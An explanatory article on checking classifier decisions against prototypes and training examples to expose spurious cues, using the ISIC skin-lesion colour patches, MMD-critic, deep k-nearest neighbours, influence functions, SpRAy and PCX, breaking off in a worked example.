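# Checking classifier decisions against representative training examples

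## Spurious correlations and the idea of checking a decision against examples

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of several classes, for example a photograph of a mole to "benign" or "malignant". It learns whatever separates the classes in its labelled training examples. Sometimes that includes a spurious signal, a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A classifier that uses such a signal can be right on many inputs and still be unsafe, because the signal may not accompany the same class in other data.

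One way to look for spurious correlations is to compare a decision with prototypes. A prototype represents many cases, and can be a training example, part of one, or a typical pattern of feature use. A prototype check is any procedure that judges a decision by comparing it with prototypes or selected training examples. For example, if a classifier labels a new image of a mole as benign, the check might display the most similar benign training images so that a doctor can see what they have in common with the new one.

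### Coloured patches in a skin-cancer archive

Many researchers train skin-cancer classifiers on the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions). A large share of its benign images also show a bright, elliptical coloured patch next to the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones.

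Accounts differ on what the patches are. Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts, while Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, at one point call them band-aids. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* describes coloured marking disks in several thousand images of ordinary moles and reports that early networks in that project learned to use them as cues. Whatever they are, the patches are not part of the lesion and have no bearing on whether it is cancerous.

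In this collection, though, every image that contains a patch is benign. The absence of a patch is also informative, since 19.5% of the images without one are malignant, compared with 11.5% of the whole collection. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the labels, and the usual training objective has no term for how the network arrives at an answer. A network that can detect the patch can therefore reduce its errors by using it.

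Detecting it is easy because of how an image classifier works. Nauta and colleagues used VGG16, a standard network. Its first layers turn an image's pixels into measurements of visual features, and its final three layers combine these measurements into two outputs, the probabilities that the lesion is benign and that it is malignant. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe the general scheme in two steps. An encoder *f* maps the image *x* to a list of numbers, *z* = *f*(*x*), and a classification head *C* maps that list to a prediction, *ŷ* = *C*(*z*).

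A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space with *n* dimensions. A network represents each input internally as such a list, and the space of these points is called its latent space. The similarity of two inputs can be measured there, because two images lie close together when the network responds to them in nearly the same way. An image's position does not depend only on properties of skin. A coloured patch shifts the point just as a ragged border does, so two images may be close partly because both contain patches.

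Nauta and colleagues kept the feature-extracting layers unchanged from earlier training on other pictures and adapted only the final layers to the skin images. The network could therefore detect bright ellipses before it was shown any lesions, and it learned from the archive only to associate them with the word "benign".

### Why test accuracy misses the problem

Researchers normally estimate a classifier's quality by training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Nauta and colleagues split their images at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. A random split preserves the correlation, so patches appear only beside benign lesions in the test images too. Because no test image shows a cancer with a patch, the test cannot detect the most dangerous error, in which the classifier calls a cancer benign because a patch lies next to it.

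Accuracy would be a poor measure here, since a program that labeled every lesion benign would be right 88.5% of the time. The usual measures are sensitivity, the share of malignant images that the classifier labels malignant, and specificity, the share of benign images that it labels benign. Nauta and colleagues used both to compare a classifier trained on the original images with one trained on copies in which software had painted skin over the patches.

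| Test images | Measure | Trained on original images | Trained with patches painted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| All | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, with patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, without patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |

The classifier trained on the original images is a bad choice for someone who cares most about not missing cancers, even though the two classifiers perform similarly on the full test set and this one has the higher sensitivity. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, its sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, while the other classifier's fell from 0.839 to 0.512.

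Rieger and colleagues had found the same limitation a year earlier in a different measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. A network trained on all the images and a network trained only on images without patches both reached 0.93 on the full test set. On just the test images without patches, their scores were still close, at 0.87 and 0.88.

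A correlation that holds throughout the test data can make the worse classifier look better. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, deliberately created this situation by training a network on dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs. On test images with the same colouring, it was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a network trained on unaltered pictures. When the colours in the test images were reversed, its accuracy dropped to 45.8%, while the other network's was 89.2%.

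Scoring groups of images separately shows differences in accuracy that a single average hides. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a standard network was right on 96.5% of benign images with a patch, 55.9% of benign images without one and 79.6% of cancerous images. The mean of the three is 77.3%.

The gap of 40 points between the two benign groups is not necessarily the effect of the patch. The classifier that Nauta and colleagues trained with the patches painted over has a similar gap (0.999 against 0.586), and it still scores 0.993 on the first group when the patches are removed from the test images as well. Patches seem to appear mostly beside lesions that are easy to recognise as benign. Heo and colleagues suspect that these pictures are easier to classify because their scale is consistently lower. In a classifier that uses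 the patch, some of the gap may still come from it, but we can't tell how much from the size of the gap alone.

A classifier relies on a feature, such as the patch, if changing that feature alone changes its output. Penzel and Denzler explain why records of past performance do not settle whether it does. They draw on a hierarchy from the theory of causation, which separates questions about what occurs together from questions about what would happen if someone changed something. A theorem about this hierarchy states that, in general, data about what occurs together cannot be used to determine what a change would do. Accuracy figures, including figures by group, are data about what occurs together.

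In practice, someone must also suspect the patches before they can score images with and without them separately or edit them out, and skin images contain many other possible spurious cues. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses annotations for seven kinds of artefact: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches on the skin. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) went through the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC collection and marked 9,187 cases of darkened borders, 3,445 of rulers and 621 of ink. They did not mark coloured patches. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) extends the concern to general-purpose models that take in text and images together and can classify a lesion after a handful of examples in the prompt.

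Müller and Berens list several names researchers use for the phenomenon: shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour. The last refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

### Judging a new case by known cases

Looking at examples could help people find spurious correlations without having to specify a suspected feature in advance. If a doctor sees the training images most similar to the one being classified, they might notice an odd element that the images share.

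People judged new cases by known ones long before neural networks existed. For example, a lawyer argues from precedent, and a mechanic remembers another car with the same symptoms. In the early 1980s, Roger Schank and his students at Yale University turned this practice into a method for computers called case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solutions of similar past problems. In the standard four-step procedure, the system retrieves relevant cases from memory, reuses their solution on the new problem, revises the result after trying it out, and retains the outcome as a new case. Lockheed's CLAVIER, one of the first such systems in commercial use, applied this method to arranging composite parts for baking in an industrial oven.

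A case-based system stores its cases and generalises from them only when a new problem arrives, so its answer comes from the case it retrieves. An ordinary neural network generalises during training and stores the result in its weights, so it doesn't retrieve earlier images when it classifies a new mole. If someone then places a similar training image beside the new one, the resemblance may be real, but the network did not reach its answer by comparing the two.

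The stored cases also differ from those in case-based reasoning, which usually include notes on how someone reached the solution. An ISIC image comes with a diagnosis, from laboratory examination of the tissue or from expert consensus, but no record of which parts of the image support it, so whoever compares two images has to work that out. Critics of case-based reasoning complain that it generalises from anecdotes. The coloured patches present a different problem, because nearly nine thousand cases support the generalisation and it is still wrong.

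Some prototype checks are post hoc explanations, which are computed for a finished model that was not designed to provide them. The network does not use examples to reach its decision, and the comparison is added afterwards. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, score how much each internal feature of a trained network contributed to a particular decision and compare those scores with patterns typical of the class. Each of these patterns is a prototype, illustrated by the nearest training image. They propose issuing a warning when a decision departs from the usual patterns and using a close match for "positively validating predictions". The method requires no retraining or changes to the network and does not affect its output.

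Other researchers change the classifier itself. Part-prototype networks score each class by how closely regions of the input match stored prototypes, so the comparison is a step in computing the answer. This removes one worry about post hoc checks, that the displayed similarity played no part in the decision. But a person still can't tell from the score alone what made the region and the prototype match.

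### The inference a prototype check invites

Suppose a classifier calls a new lesion benign, and the check returns three training images of benign lesions that look much like it, all round and evenly brown with a smooth border. A doctor would naturally find this reassuring, but that reasoning requires four premises.

1. The prototypes represent how the model decides.
2. What the model scores as similar is similar in ways a person can see.
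3. The reported similarities account for the decision.
4. A person can tell whether the shared features are legitimate.

Therefore the decision does not rest on a spurious signal.

The conclusion is strong because it rules out every spurious signal, including the coloured patch and signals nobody has thought of. Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold.

The three images might be typical of benign moles but not of how the classifier recognizes them, because it could be classifying nearly half of the benign class with the help of a patch that none of the three contains. Or the images might be well chosen, but their closeness in latent space comes from lighting or image resolution while the doctor attributes it to the smooth border. The border might also be what made the images similar to the classifier, but have added so little to the score that something else in the picture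 would have determined the answer anyway.

Finally, the display might be accurate, with a patch plainly visible in all four pictures, but the doctor might take the patch for ordinary clinic equipment and ignore it. It is not always simple to judge which features a classifier can legitimately use. Rieger and colleagues want classifiers to be "right for the right reasons", and they say explicitly that the practitioner has to specify those reasons. This is easy for patches once someone has noticed them, but harder for ruler marks. Ruler marks appear more often beside malignant lesions, plausibly because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. A classifier that used the ruler would then be relying on real medical information, but that information would be a doctor's earlier suspicion rather than anything in the skin.

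## Which training examples count as representative

Checking a classifier's decision against prototypes assumes that the prototypes represent how the model decides. In this section, prototypes are whole training examples rather than patterns of feature use. People may call an example representative because it is typical of its class, lies near the new case in latent space, or influenced the decision.

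An image can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the most ordinary mole in the benign class may have had almost no effect on how the classifier classifies a particular lesion, and the image with the largest effect may look odd. Influence is the most directly relevant to the premise, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure.

### Typical of the class

The simplest summary of a class is its centroid, the average of its members' latent vectors. The centroid rarely matches a real image and can represent something that does not exist. Suppose one coordinate of the latent space is 1 for images with a coloured patch and 0 for images without. If half the class has patches, the centroid's value is 0.5, which no image in the class has. A medoid avoids this problem because it is a member of the class, the one with the smallest total distance to the others. The survey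 *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes clustering methods that divide a dataset into groups and return a medoid for each, which can serve as a prototype.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, look for a small set of images whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. They measure closeness with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities. It requires a kernel, a function *k* that gives the similarity of two images. A common choice equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For *n* images *x* and *m* prototypes *p*, the squared discrepancy is

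MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity among all the images, which stays the same whatever the prototypes are. The second grows when the prototypes lie close to many images, and since the formula subtracts it, this lowers the discrepancy. The third grows when the prototypes resemble one another, so it penalises redundant choices.

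There are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 prototypes from 1,000 images, too many to try, so the usual procedure is a greedy search, which *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes for a single class. The search starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the image that lowers MMD² the most.

The greedy search achieves at least 63% of the largest possible improvement under certain strict conditions, which Jitkrittum (2017) lists in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides on the paper. With 100 images, the similarity between any two must be less than about a millionth of an image's similarity to itself. Pictures of the same kind of mole will not meet this condition under any useful kernel. The greedy search may still work well on them, but the 63% guarantee does not apply.

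Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough, because people over-generalise from them. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, therefore also selects criticisms, which are images that the prototypes represent badly. It finds them with a "witness function",

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *p*ⱼ),

which is the average similarity of *x* to the whole dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent images like *x*, and a negative value means that they over-represent them. MMD-critic chooses images for which *f* is far from zero in either direction. It also has a term that rewards diversity, so that the criticisms do not all show the same oddity.

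### One hundred images, two prototypes

A small example shows how much depends on how common an artefact is. Suppose a benign class has 100 images and two prototypes have to summarise it. The similarity of an image to itself is 1. Two images have a similarity of 0.8 if both have a patch or neither does, and 0.2 if only one of them has a patch. The formula then gives these values of MMD², where lower is better:

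| The two prototypes | 50 of 100 images have a patch | 2 of 100 images have a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has a patch | 0.398 | 0.098 |
| One has a patch | 0.098 | 0.374 |
| Both have a patch | 0.398 | 1.250 |

With these similarities, the best pair of prototypes includes an image with a patch only if more than 25 of the 100 images have one. When 50 images have patches, one of the two prototypes has a patch, and anyone who looks at them will see it. Neither prototype has one when only 2 images do. In the ISIC archive, 46% of the benign images show a patch, so they would pass this threshold if the kernel responded to patches as strongly as it does here.

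Criticisms help reveal the rare patch. Each of the 96 remaining plain images has an average similarity of 0.790 to the class and 0.800 to the prototypes, so its witness value is −0.010. For each of the two images with patches, the averages are 0.214 and 0.200, so the value is +0.014. The first criticism is therefore an image with a patch. The diversity term then makes the second criticism a plain image, because the two patched images are very similar to each other.

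The margin between 0.014 and 0.010 is narrow, though. In a real class, images with hair, ruler marks or unusual pigment would also be candidates for the same few places, so an image with a rare patch could easily be left out.

Criticisms can also draw attention to what most examples have in common. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies MMD-critic to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects. Many of the criticisms for the aeroplane class show planes on a white background, from which the survey concludes that most of the planes in the collection are in the sky. A viewer might overlook the sky in the prototypes because it is expected there, but the exceptions make it noticeable as a feature that a classifier could use.

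There is little evidence that criticisms help people understand a class. In the pilot study by Kim and colleagues, which Jitkrittum reproduces, four participants assigned animal pictures to groups with 87.5% accuracy when they saw prototypes and criticisms, and 75% with prototypes alone. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports the opposite for MMD-critic, with 50.6% for prototypes and criticisms and 53.2% for prototypes alone.

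None of these calculations uses the classifier's decisions, which is the larger problem for a prototype check. Patches in the prototypes show that patches are common in the class, but the classifier may ignore them. The classifier might also use a patch that is too rare to appear in the prototypes. The similarities may not come from the classifier either, since the kernel can work on raw pixels or on another network's latent space. Kim and colleagues leave kernels that depend on the model under study to future work.

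### Near the new case

A summary of the benign class is the same for every lesion the classifier calls benign, whereas nearest neighbours depend on the new image. To find them, a program passes the image through the network, records its latent vector at some layer, and looks up the training images whose vectors at that layer are closest.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, reason that when a network misclassifies an image, some layer must have moved it away from images of its true class and towards images of another. Their method therefore finds the 75 nearest training images at every layer and counts how many have a different label from the one being considered. It then compares this count, which they call the label's nonconformity, with the counts for a separate set of labelled images, the calibration set.

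Suppose the method finds 300 neighbours for a new mole across a network's four layers, 290 benign and 10 malignant. The nonconformity of "benign" is 10. If 600 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 10 for their own labels, "benign" scores 600/750, or 0.80. The nonconformity of "malignant" is 290, and if only 15 calibration images have a nonconformity that high, it scores 15/750, or 0.02. The method outputs the label with the higher score, "benign". It reports that label's score, 0.80, as the credibility of the answer, and reports the confidence as one minus the other label's score, or 0.98.

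This procedure hardly changed accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the original network. Papernot and McDaniel also report that credibility averaged below 10% for distorted images and images of unfamiliar classes, while the network's own probability scores were between 20% and 50%.

A spurious signal is a harder case because it matches the training labels. Every ISIC image with a patch is benign. If the later layers place images with patches close together, a cancer next to a patch will have benign neighbours there, and the method will report strong support for the wrong answer. Credibility can show that a new image is unlike the training data, but not that the training data are misleading. Someone who looks at the neighbours has a better chance of noticing the problem, since the neighbours would all show patches.

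In the deep k-nearest neighbours method, the neighbours' labels determine the answer. An ordinary network does not use neighbours to reach its answer, so a training example may be close to the input without having affected the decision.

### Influential on the decision

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example would show this, but for the 21,804 ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues used, it would mean training 21,804 classifiers. The influence function, a tool from statistics, uses the trained model to estimate this change without retraining.

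Let *L*(*x*) be the loss on a training example *x*, which measures how wrong the model is on it. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all *n* examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to the weights) is zero, which means the gradients for the individual examples cancel out.

Now give one example *x* a little extra weight, ε. The pulls no longer cancel, and the best weights shift by a small amount Δ. That shift changes the average gradient by *H*Δ, where *H*, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. At the new minimum the gradient is zero again, so

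*H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*x*) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*).

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *x* means setting ε to −1/*n*. To get the effect on a new case *t*, multiply the shift in the weights by the gradient of the loss at *t*:

change in *L*(*t*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*).

If the result is positive, removing *x* would make the model worse on *t*, so *x* was helpful. Computing it for every training example produces a training point ranking, which orders the examples by their estimated effect on one decision. (Rankings by similarity to the new case go by the same name here.)

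To illustrate the approximation, suppose a model consists of one number, fitted to the values 2, 4 and 9 by minimising half the squared error. The best number is their mean, 5. The gradient for the value 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and *H* is 1, so the estimated shift from removing 9 is −4/3, giving 3.67. The true answer is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The estimate is poor because removing one of three examples is a large change. With 10,000 examples, the estimated shift would be off by about 0.01%.

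Influence differs from similarity in two ways. Examples on which the model does badly tend to have more influence because their gradients are large. Examples that pull the weights in a direction that few others constrain also have more influence. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, a network had to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs, which a display of the nearest fish would have left out.

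Koh and Liang's hospital example comes closest to the problem of spurious signals. They trained a simple model on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the other children, leaving 4, of whom 3 had been readmitted. This made being a child a false predictor of readmission, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data.

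Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang ranked the training patients by their influence on one misclassified child, the 4 children among them each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. A related calculation, which estimates the effect of altering a training example's features, pointed to the feature for being a child. A short list of prototypes would be very unlikely to include any of these 4 patients out of 20,000.

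### Doubts about influence in deep networks

The hospital model was a logistic regression, for which the theory holds. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a single bowl. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang worked around this by adding a constant to the Hessian, and they checked the result on a small image network. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

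That network had only 2,616 parameters, whereas VGG16, the network in the ISIC experiments, has well over 100 million. For the comparison, Koh and Liang also continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch, which probably made agreement easier. Researchers have since studied how accurate influence functions are in larger networks. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) cites several of these papers, including *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*.

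Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, found more encouraging results with BERT, a language model they adapted to two classification tasks. They ranked 10,000 training examples for each test case, removed a tenth of them and retrained the model. When they removed the most helpful tenth, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell by an average of 6.0% in one task and 11.6% in the other. Removing a random tenth changed it by −1.7% and +0.1%. This is good evidence that the top-ranked examples matter as a group, but it does not show that the estimate for any single example is accurate, and a person who sees only three or four examples is relying on single estimates.

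Computing time was another obstacle. One ranking took Han and colleagues about ten minutes on a graphics card. *idSCD* (2026) lists later methods that reduce the computation needed for attribution, including TRAK, In-Run Data Shapley, TrackStar and AirRep.

### Which measure gives sensible examples

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 ways of choosing the training example to show beside a prediction. They used three tests, which they describe as minimal requirements.

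The model randomisation test compares rankings from a trained network with those from a network with random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure does not reflect what the network learned. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example must belong to the class the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a classifier on these, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the test case. The table gives the average success rates for some of the measures.

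| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity across all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The cosine similarity of gradients did best. It measures whether training on two examples would push the weights in the same direction, regardless of the size of each gradient. The influence function also takes size into account, so a few training images with extremely large gradients ranked highest for many different test images, whatever their class. Bacha and George, whose work on images comes up below, had similar trouble with influence functions.

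The near-perfect score on the same-class test is less impressive than it looks, because the measure favours examples of the same class partly by construction. An example's gradient depends on its label. Hanawa and colleagues show that in a linear classifier the measure is the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the prediction errors. The similarity of the errors cannot be negative when the labels match, but it can be when they differ.

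The influence function's estimates may be correct despite its low score. If a picture of a dog helped a network recognise a fish, an accurate ranking would fail the same-class test. Both class tests measure whether an explanation would seem plausible to a user, and only the randomisation test concerns how the model actually works. An influential example that seems out of place may be the most useful one for someone looking for spurious signals.

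In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) still call measures of prototypes' relevance to an input underexplored. One of the three measures they propose also checks whether the examples match a subclass withheld from training.

### Using rankings to find artefacts

Han and colleagues used influence to look for a known artefact in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence that repeats words from the first often follows from it, so a classifier can do well by counting shared words.

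A classifier correctly answered that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training pairs that most influenced this answer had nothing to do with managers or with active and passive verbs. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The two texts in each influential pair shared many words, which suggests that the classifier may have reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

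To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve relating each training pair's influence to its word overlap. A high positive coefficient means that overlap is concentrated among the most influential pairs, whether they support or oppose the prediction. The test sentences came from HANS, a dataset in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The average coefficient was 0.00328 when the classifier predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, and 0.00330 when it predicted that it does not. On 50 ordinary examples, the average was 0.00065.

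The first two figures are a reason not to treat a ranking as an explanation. The influential pairs had equally high overlap whether the classifier gave the answer that overlap favours or the opposite one. Han and colleagues write that finding an artefact among the most influential examples is "a *necessary* but not *sufficient* condition" for concluding that the model used it. It is necessary only if the ranking is accurate, since a poor ranking could miss an artefact that the model uses.

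A person also has to notice what the top examples share, which is hard with photographs because they have many features in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) addresses this for text by highlighting the influential words within the influential training examples. In tests on HANS, the method marked the overlapping words with fair to good success.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extend the idea to images. They rank the training images by the cosine similarity of gradients, then calculate how much that score would change if each pixel of a training image changed slightly. The result is a map of the regions that make the training image relevant to the new case.

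In one test, the training images of sheep had a red square added in the corner, while the training images of cows and all the test images were unaltered. The classifier learned to use the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, a standard method that highlights important regions of the input, mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square because the test image did not contain one. The top-ranked training image was a sheep with a square, and the map of important regions for that image highlighted the square.

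Training examples have an advantage over any method that examines only the input when the absence of a feature is informative. In the ISIC archive, for example, a missing patch is informative, but a heatmap of the new lesion can't mark it.

Bacha and George also varied the share of training images with the square. As the classifier's accuracy on sheep fell, the maps gave the square more importance, so the method seems to respond to how much the classifier relies on the square and not just to its bright red shape. In a separate check, they kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels and trained the network for one more step on the resulting image. This reduced the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. Because they had planted the square themselves and knew where to look, the experiment with the square does not show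 how often the method would lead someone to an artefact nobody suspected.

*UNMASK* (2026) analyzes text classifiers in two separate steps. It first searches the training data for attributes correlated with a label, then uses a causal analysis of the model to find which of those attributes the classifier relies on.

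## Comparing how one decision was reached with how its class is usually decided

A training example can resemble a new case, or influence how a classifier handles it, without showing which features the classifier used. Other prototype checks compare the features used in one decision with those the classifier usually uses for that class. In this section, "prototype" therefore means a typical pattern of feature use.

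The main example is Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which Dreyer and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in 2024. PCX scores how ordinary each new decision is, so people don't have to study every decision by hand. But if a classifier often uses a spurious signal, decisions that rely on it will look ordinary.

### Grouping decisions by their heatmaps

A predecessor of PCX groups decisions by which parts of the image mattered. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, but the Fisher vector classifier was using a copyright tag that appeared in a corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures.

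The researchers discovered this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's output score among the parts of the input. LRP starts at the output and works backwards. Each neuron passes its share of the score, its relevance, to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* in the previous layer to neuron *j*, usually the activation of *i* multiplied by the connection weight.

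Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, and two neurons contributed 8 and 2 to it. These contributions are their relevances. If the neuron with relevance 8 got three quarters of its input from one neuron and a quarter from another, LRP passes 6 to the first and 2 to the second. The total remains 10 at every layer. Once LRP reaches the pixels, their relevances form a heatmap of the image.

The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, and the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The edits are better evidence than the heatmaps that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the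 tag, because they show what happens when only the tag changes.

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the same team developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and links each one to those most similar to it. Spectral clustering then groups heatmaps that are more strongly linked to each other than to the rest. A person inspects the groups that stand out and decides whether each shows a sensible way of recognising the object.

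SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures. In one, the relevant region was the horse and rider, and in another it was hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding. In the remaining two it was the copyright tag, in portrait pictures for one group and landscape pictures for the other. The tag probably formed two groups because it fell in different places once the heatmaps were resized. SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, so it can separate decisions that use the same feature in different positions.

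The method also showed that the neural network had learned to use the padding around aeroplane pictures. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes themselves. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded the edges of the others, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

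*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy with a score for how cleanly the groups in each class separate, which helps people decide which classes to inspect first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to classifiers trained to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

### Scoring features instead of pixels

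PCX also uses LRP, but it stops at a layer inside the network instead of continuing to the pixels. In the image networks Dreyer and colleagues used, each layer consists of channels, and a channel responds to the same kind of pattern wherever it appears in the image. PCX sums a channel's relevance over all positions to get a single number, its concept relevance, so a copyright tag would produce much the same number in any corner of the image.

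Concept relevance is different from activation, which measures how strongly a channel responds to the image. A channel that responds to water may be very active in a picture of a flamingo on a lake but have zero concept relevance because it contributes nothing to the score for "flamingo".

Channels have no built-in names such as "water". To help people interpret a channel, PCX displays the training images in which it was most relevant, cropped to the relevant region. If these crops all show feathers, a person may name the concept "feather".

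A late layer of VGG16, one of the networks in the study, has 512 channels, so PCX describes each decision with a list of 512 relevance scores. It scales each list so that the absolute values add up to 100%.

### Fitting the prototypes

For each class, PCX computes these lists for the training images and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them. A Gaussian is the familiar bell-shaped distribution, here in many dimensions, and a mixture adds several of them together:

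*p*(*ν*) = Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ *N*(*ν*; *μ*ᵢ, *Σ*ᵢ)

In this formula, *ν* is the list of concept relevances for a decision. Each Gaussian *N* is one prototype. Its mean *μ*ᵢ is the typical pattern of feature use, and its covariance matrix *Σ*ᵢ describes how much each relevance varies and which ones vary together. The weight *λ*ᵢ is the prototype's share of the class. PCX illustrates each mean with the training images closest to it.

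The user chooses how many prototypes each class gets. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate the effect of this choice with the fireboat class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A single prototype shows fireboats spraying water, but when the class has more prototypes, boats that are not spraying get their own.

When the classifier makes a new decision, PCX computes three things:

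- The log-likelihood, log *p*(*ν*), measures how ordinary the decision is for the predicted class. A low value is a reason for a warning.
- The nearest prototype is the one whose Gaussian has the highest density at *ν*.
- The difference vector, Δ = *ν* − *μ*, shows which features the classifier used more or less than in that prototype.

In one example from Dreyer and colleagues, a network correctly labels a picture "flamingo", with a log-likelihood slightly lower than usual for the class. The nearest prototype shows flamingos standing in water. Compared with the prototype, feathers are 0.3 percentage points more relevant, water is 2.0 points more relevant, and red colouring is 3.0 points less relevant. The bird is paler than usual and has more water around it.

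The comparison shows that red is missing, which a heatmap of the picture alone could not show. Fraunhofer HHI, where the method was developed, presents this as an advantage over many other explanation methods in its summary *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has only two concepts, feather and water, and the class "flamingo" has one prototype, with a mean relevance of 0.6 for feather and 0.2 for water. Typical flamingo decisions therefore rely mostly on feathers. The two relevances vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new decision has a relevance of 0.3 for feather and 0.5 for water.

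The difference vector is (−0.3, +0.3), so the classifier under-used feathers and over-used water. Each relevance is three standard deviations from its mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations, is

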